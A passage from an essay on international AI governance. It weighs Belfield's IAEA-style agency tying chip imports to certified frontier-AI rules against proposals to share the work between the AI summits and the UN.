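Belfield would join the two aims through a bargain. His International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also monitoring safeguards. Only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a material reason to take part, which they lack under voluntary summit texts. But a poor country that could not set up such rules would lose access to the chips it needed for its own development. The agency would also mostly offer access, so it might do little for someone harmed by an unfair system. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to set up.

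Governments could start sooner by dividing the work between the summits and the UN. Velasco and colleagues propose that the summits concentrate on advanced AI, coordinate their meeting dates with the UN's and exchange information with it. Konstantinos Komaitis, writing for DFRLab after the New Delhi summit, wanted the UN's dialogue and its new scientific panel to take up problems the summit had avoided, including deepfakes, information warfare and the environmental effects of large models. He also wanted the UN to develop measurable indicators and shared safety frameworks, so he would not leave safety to the summits.

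The UN has an advantage over Track 2 because the members of Track 1 would not control the UN's agenda. But the governments that sent their views to the UN before July put capacity-building first, so everyday harms might not get much attention there either. Countries outside the small group would still have no say over extreme risks. They would gain some influence if the group had to report its decisions to the UN and answer questions from any member state. The group could do this without disclosing how a model had helped with a weapon.
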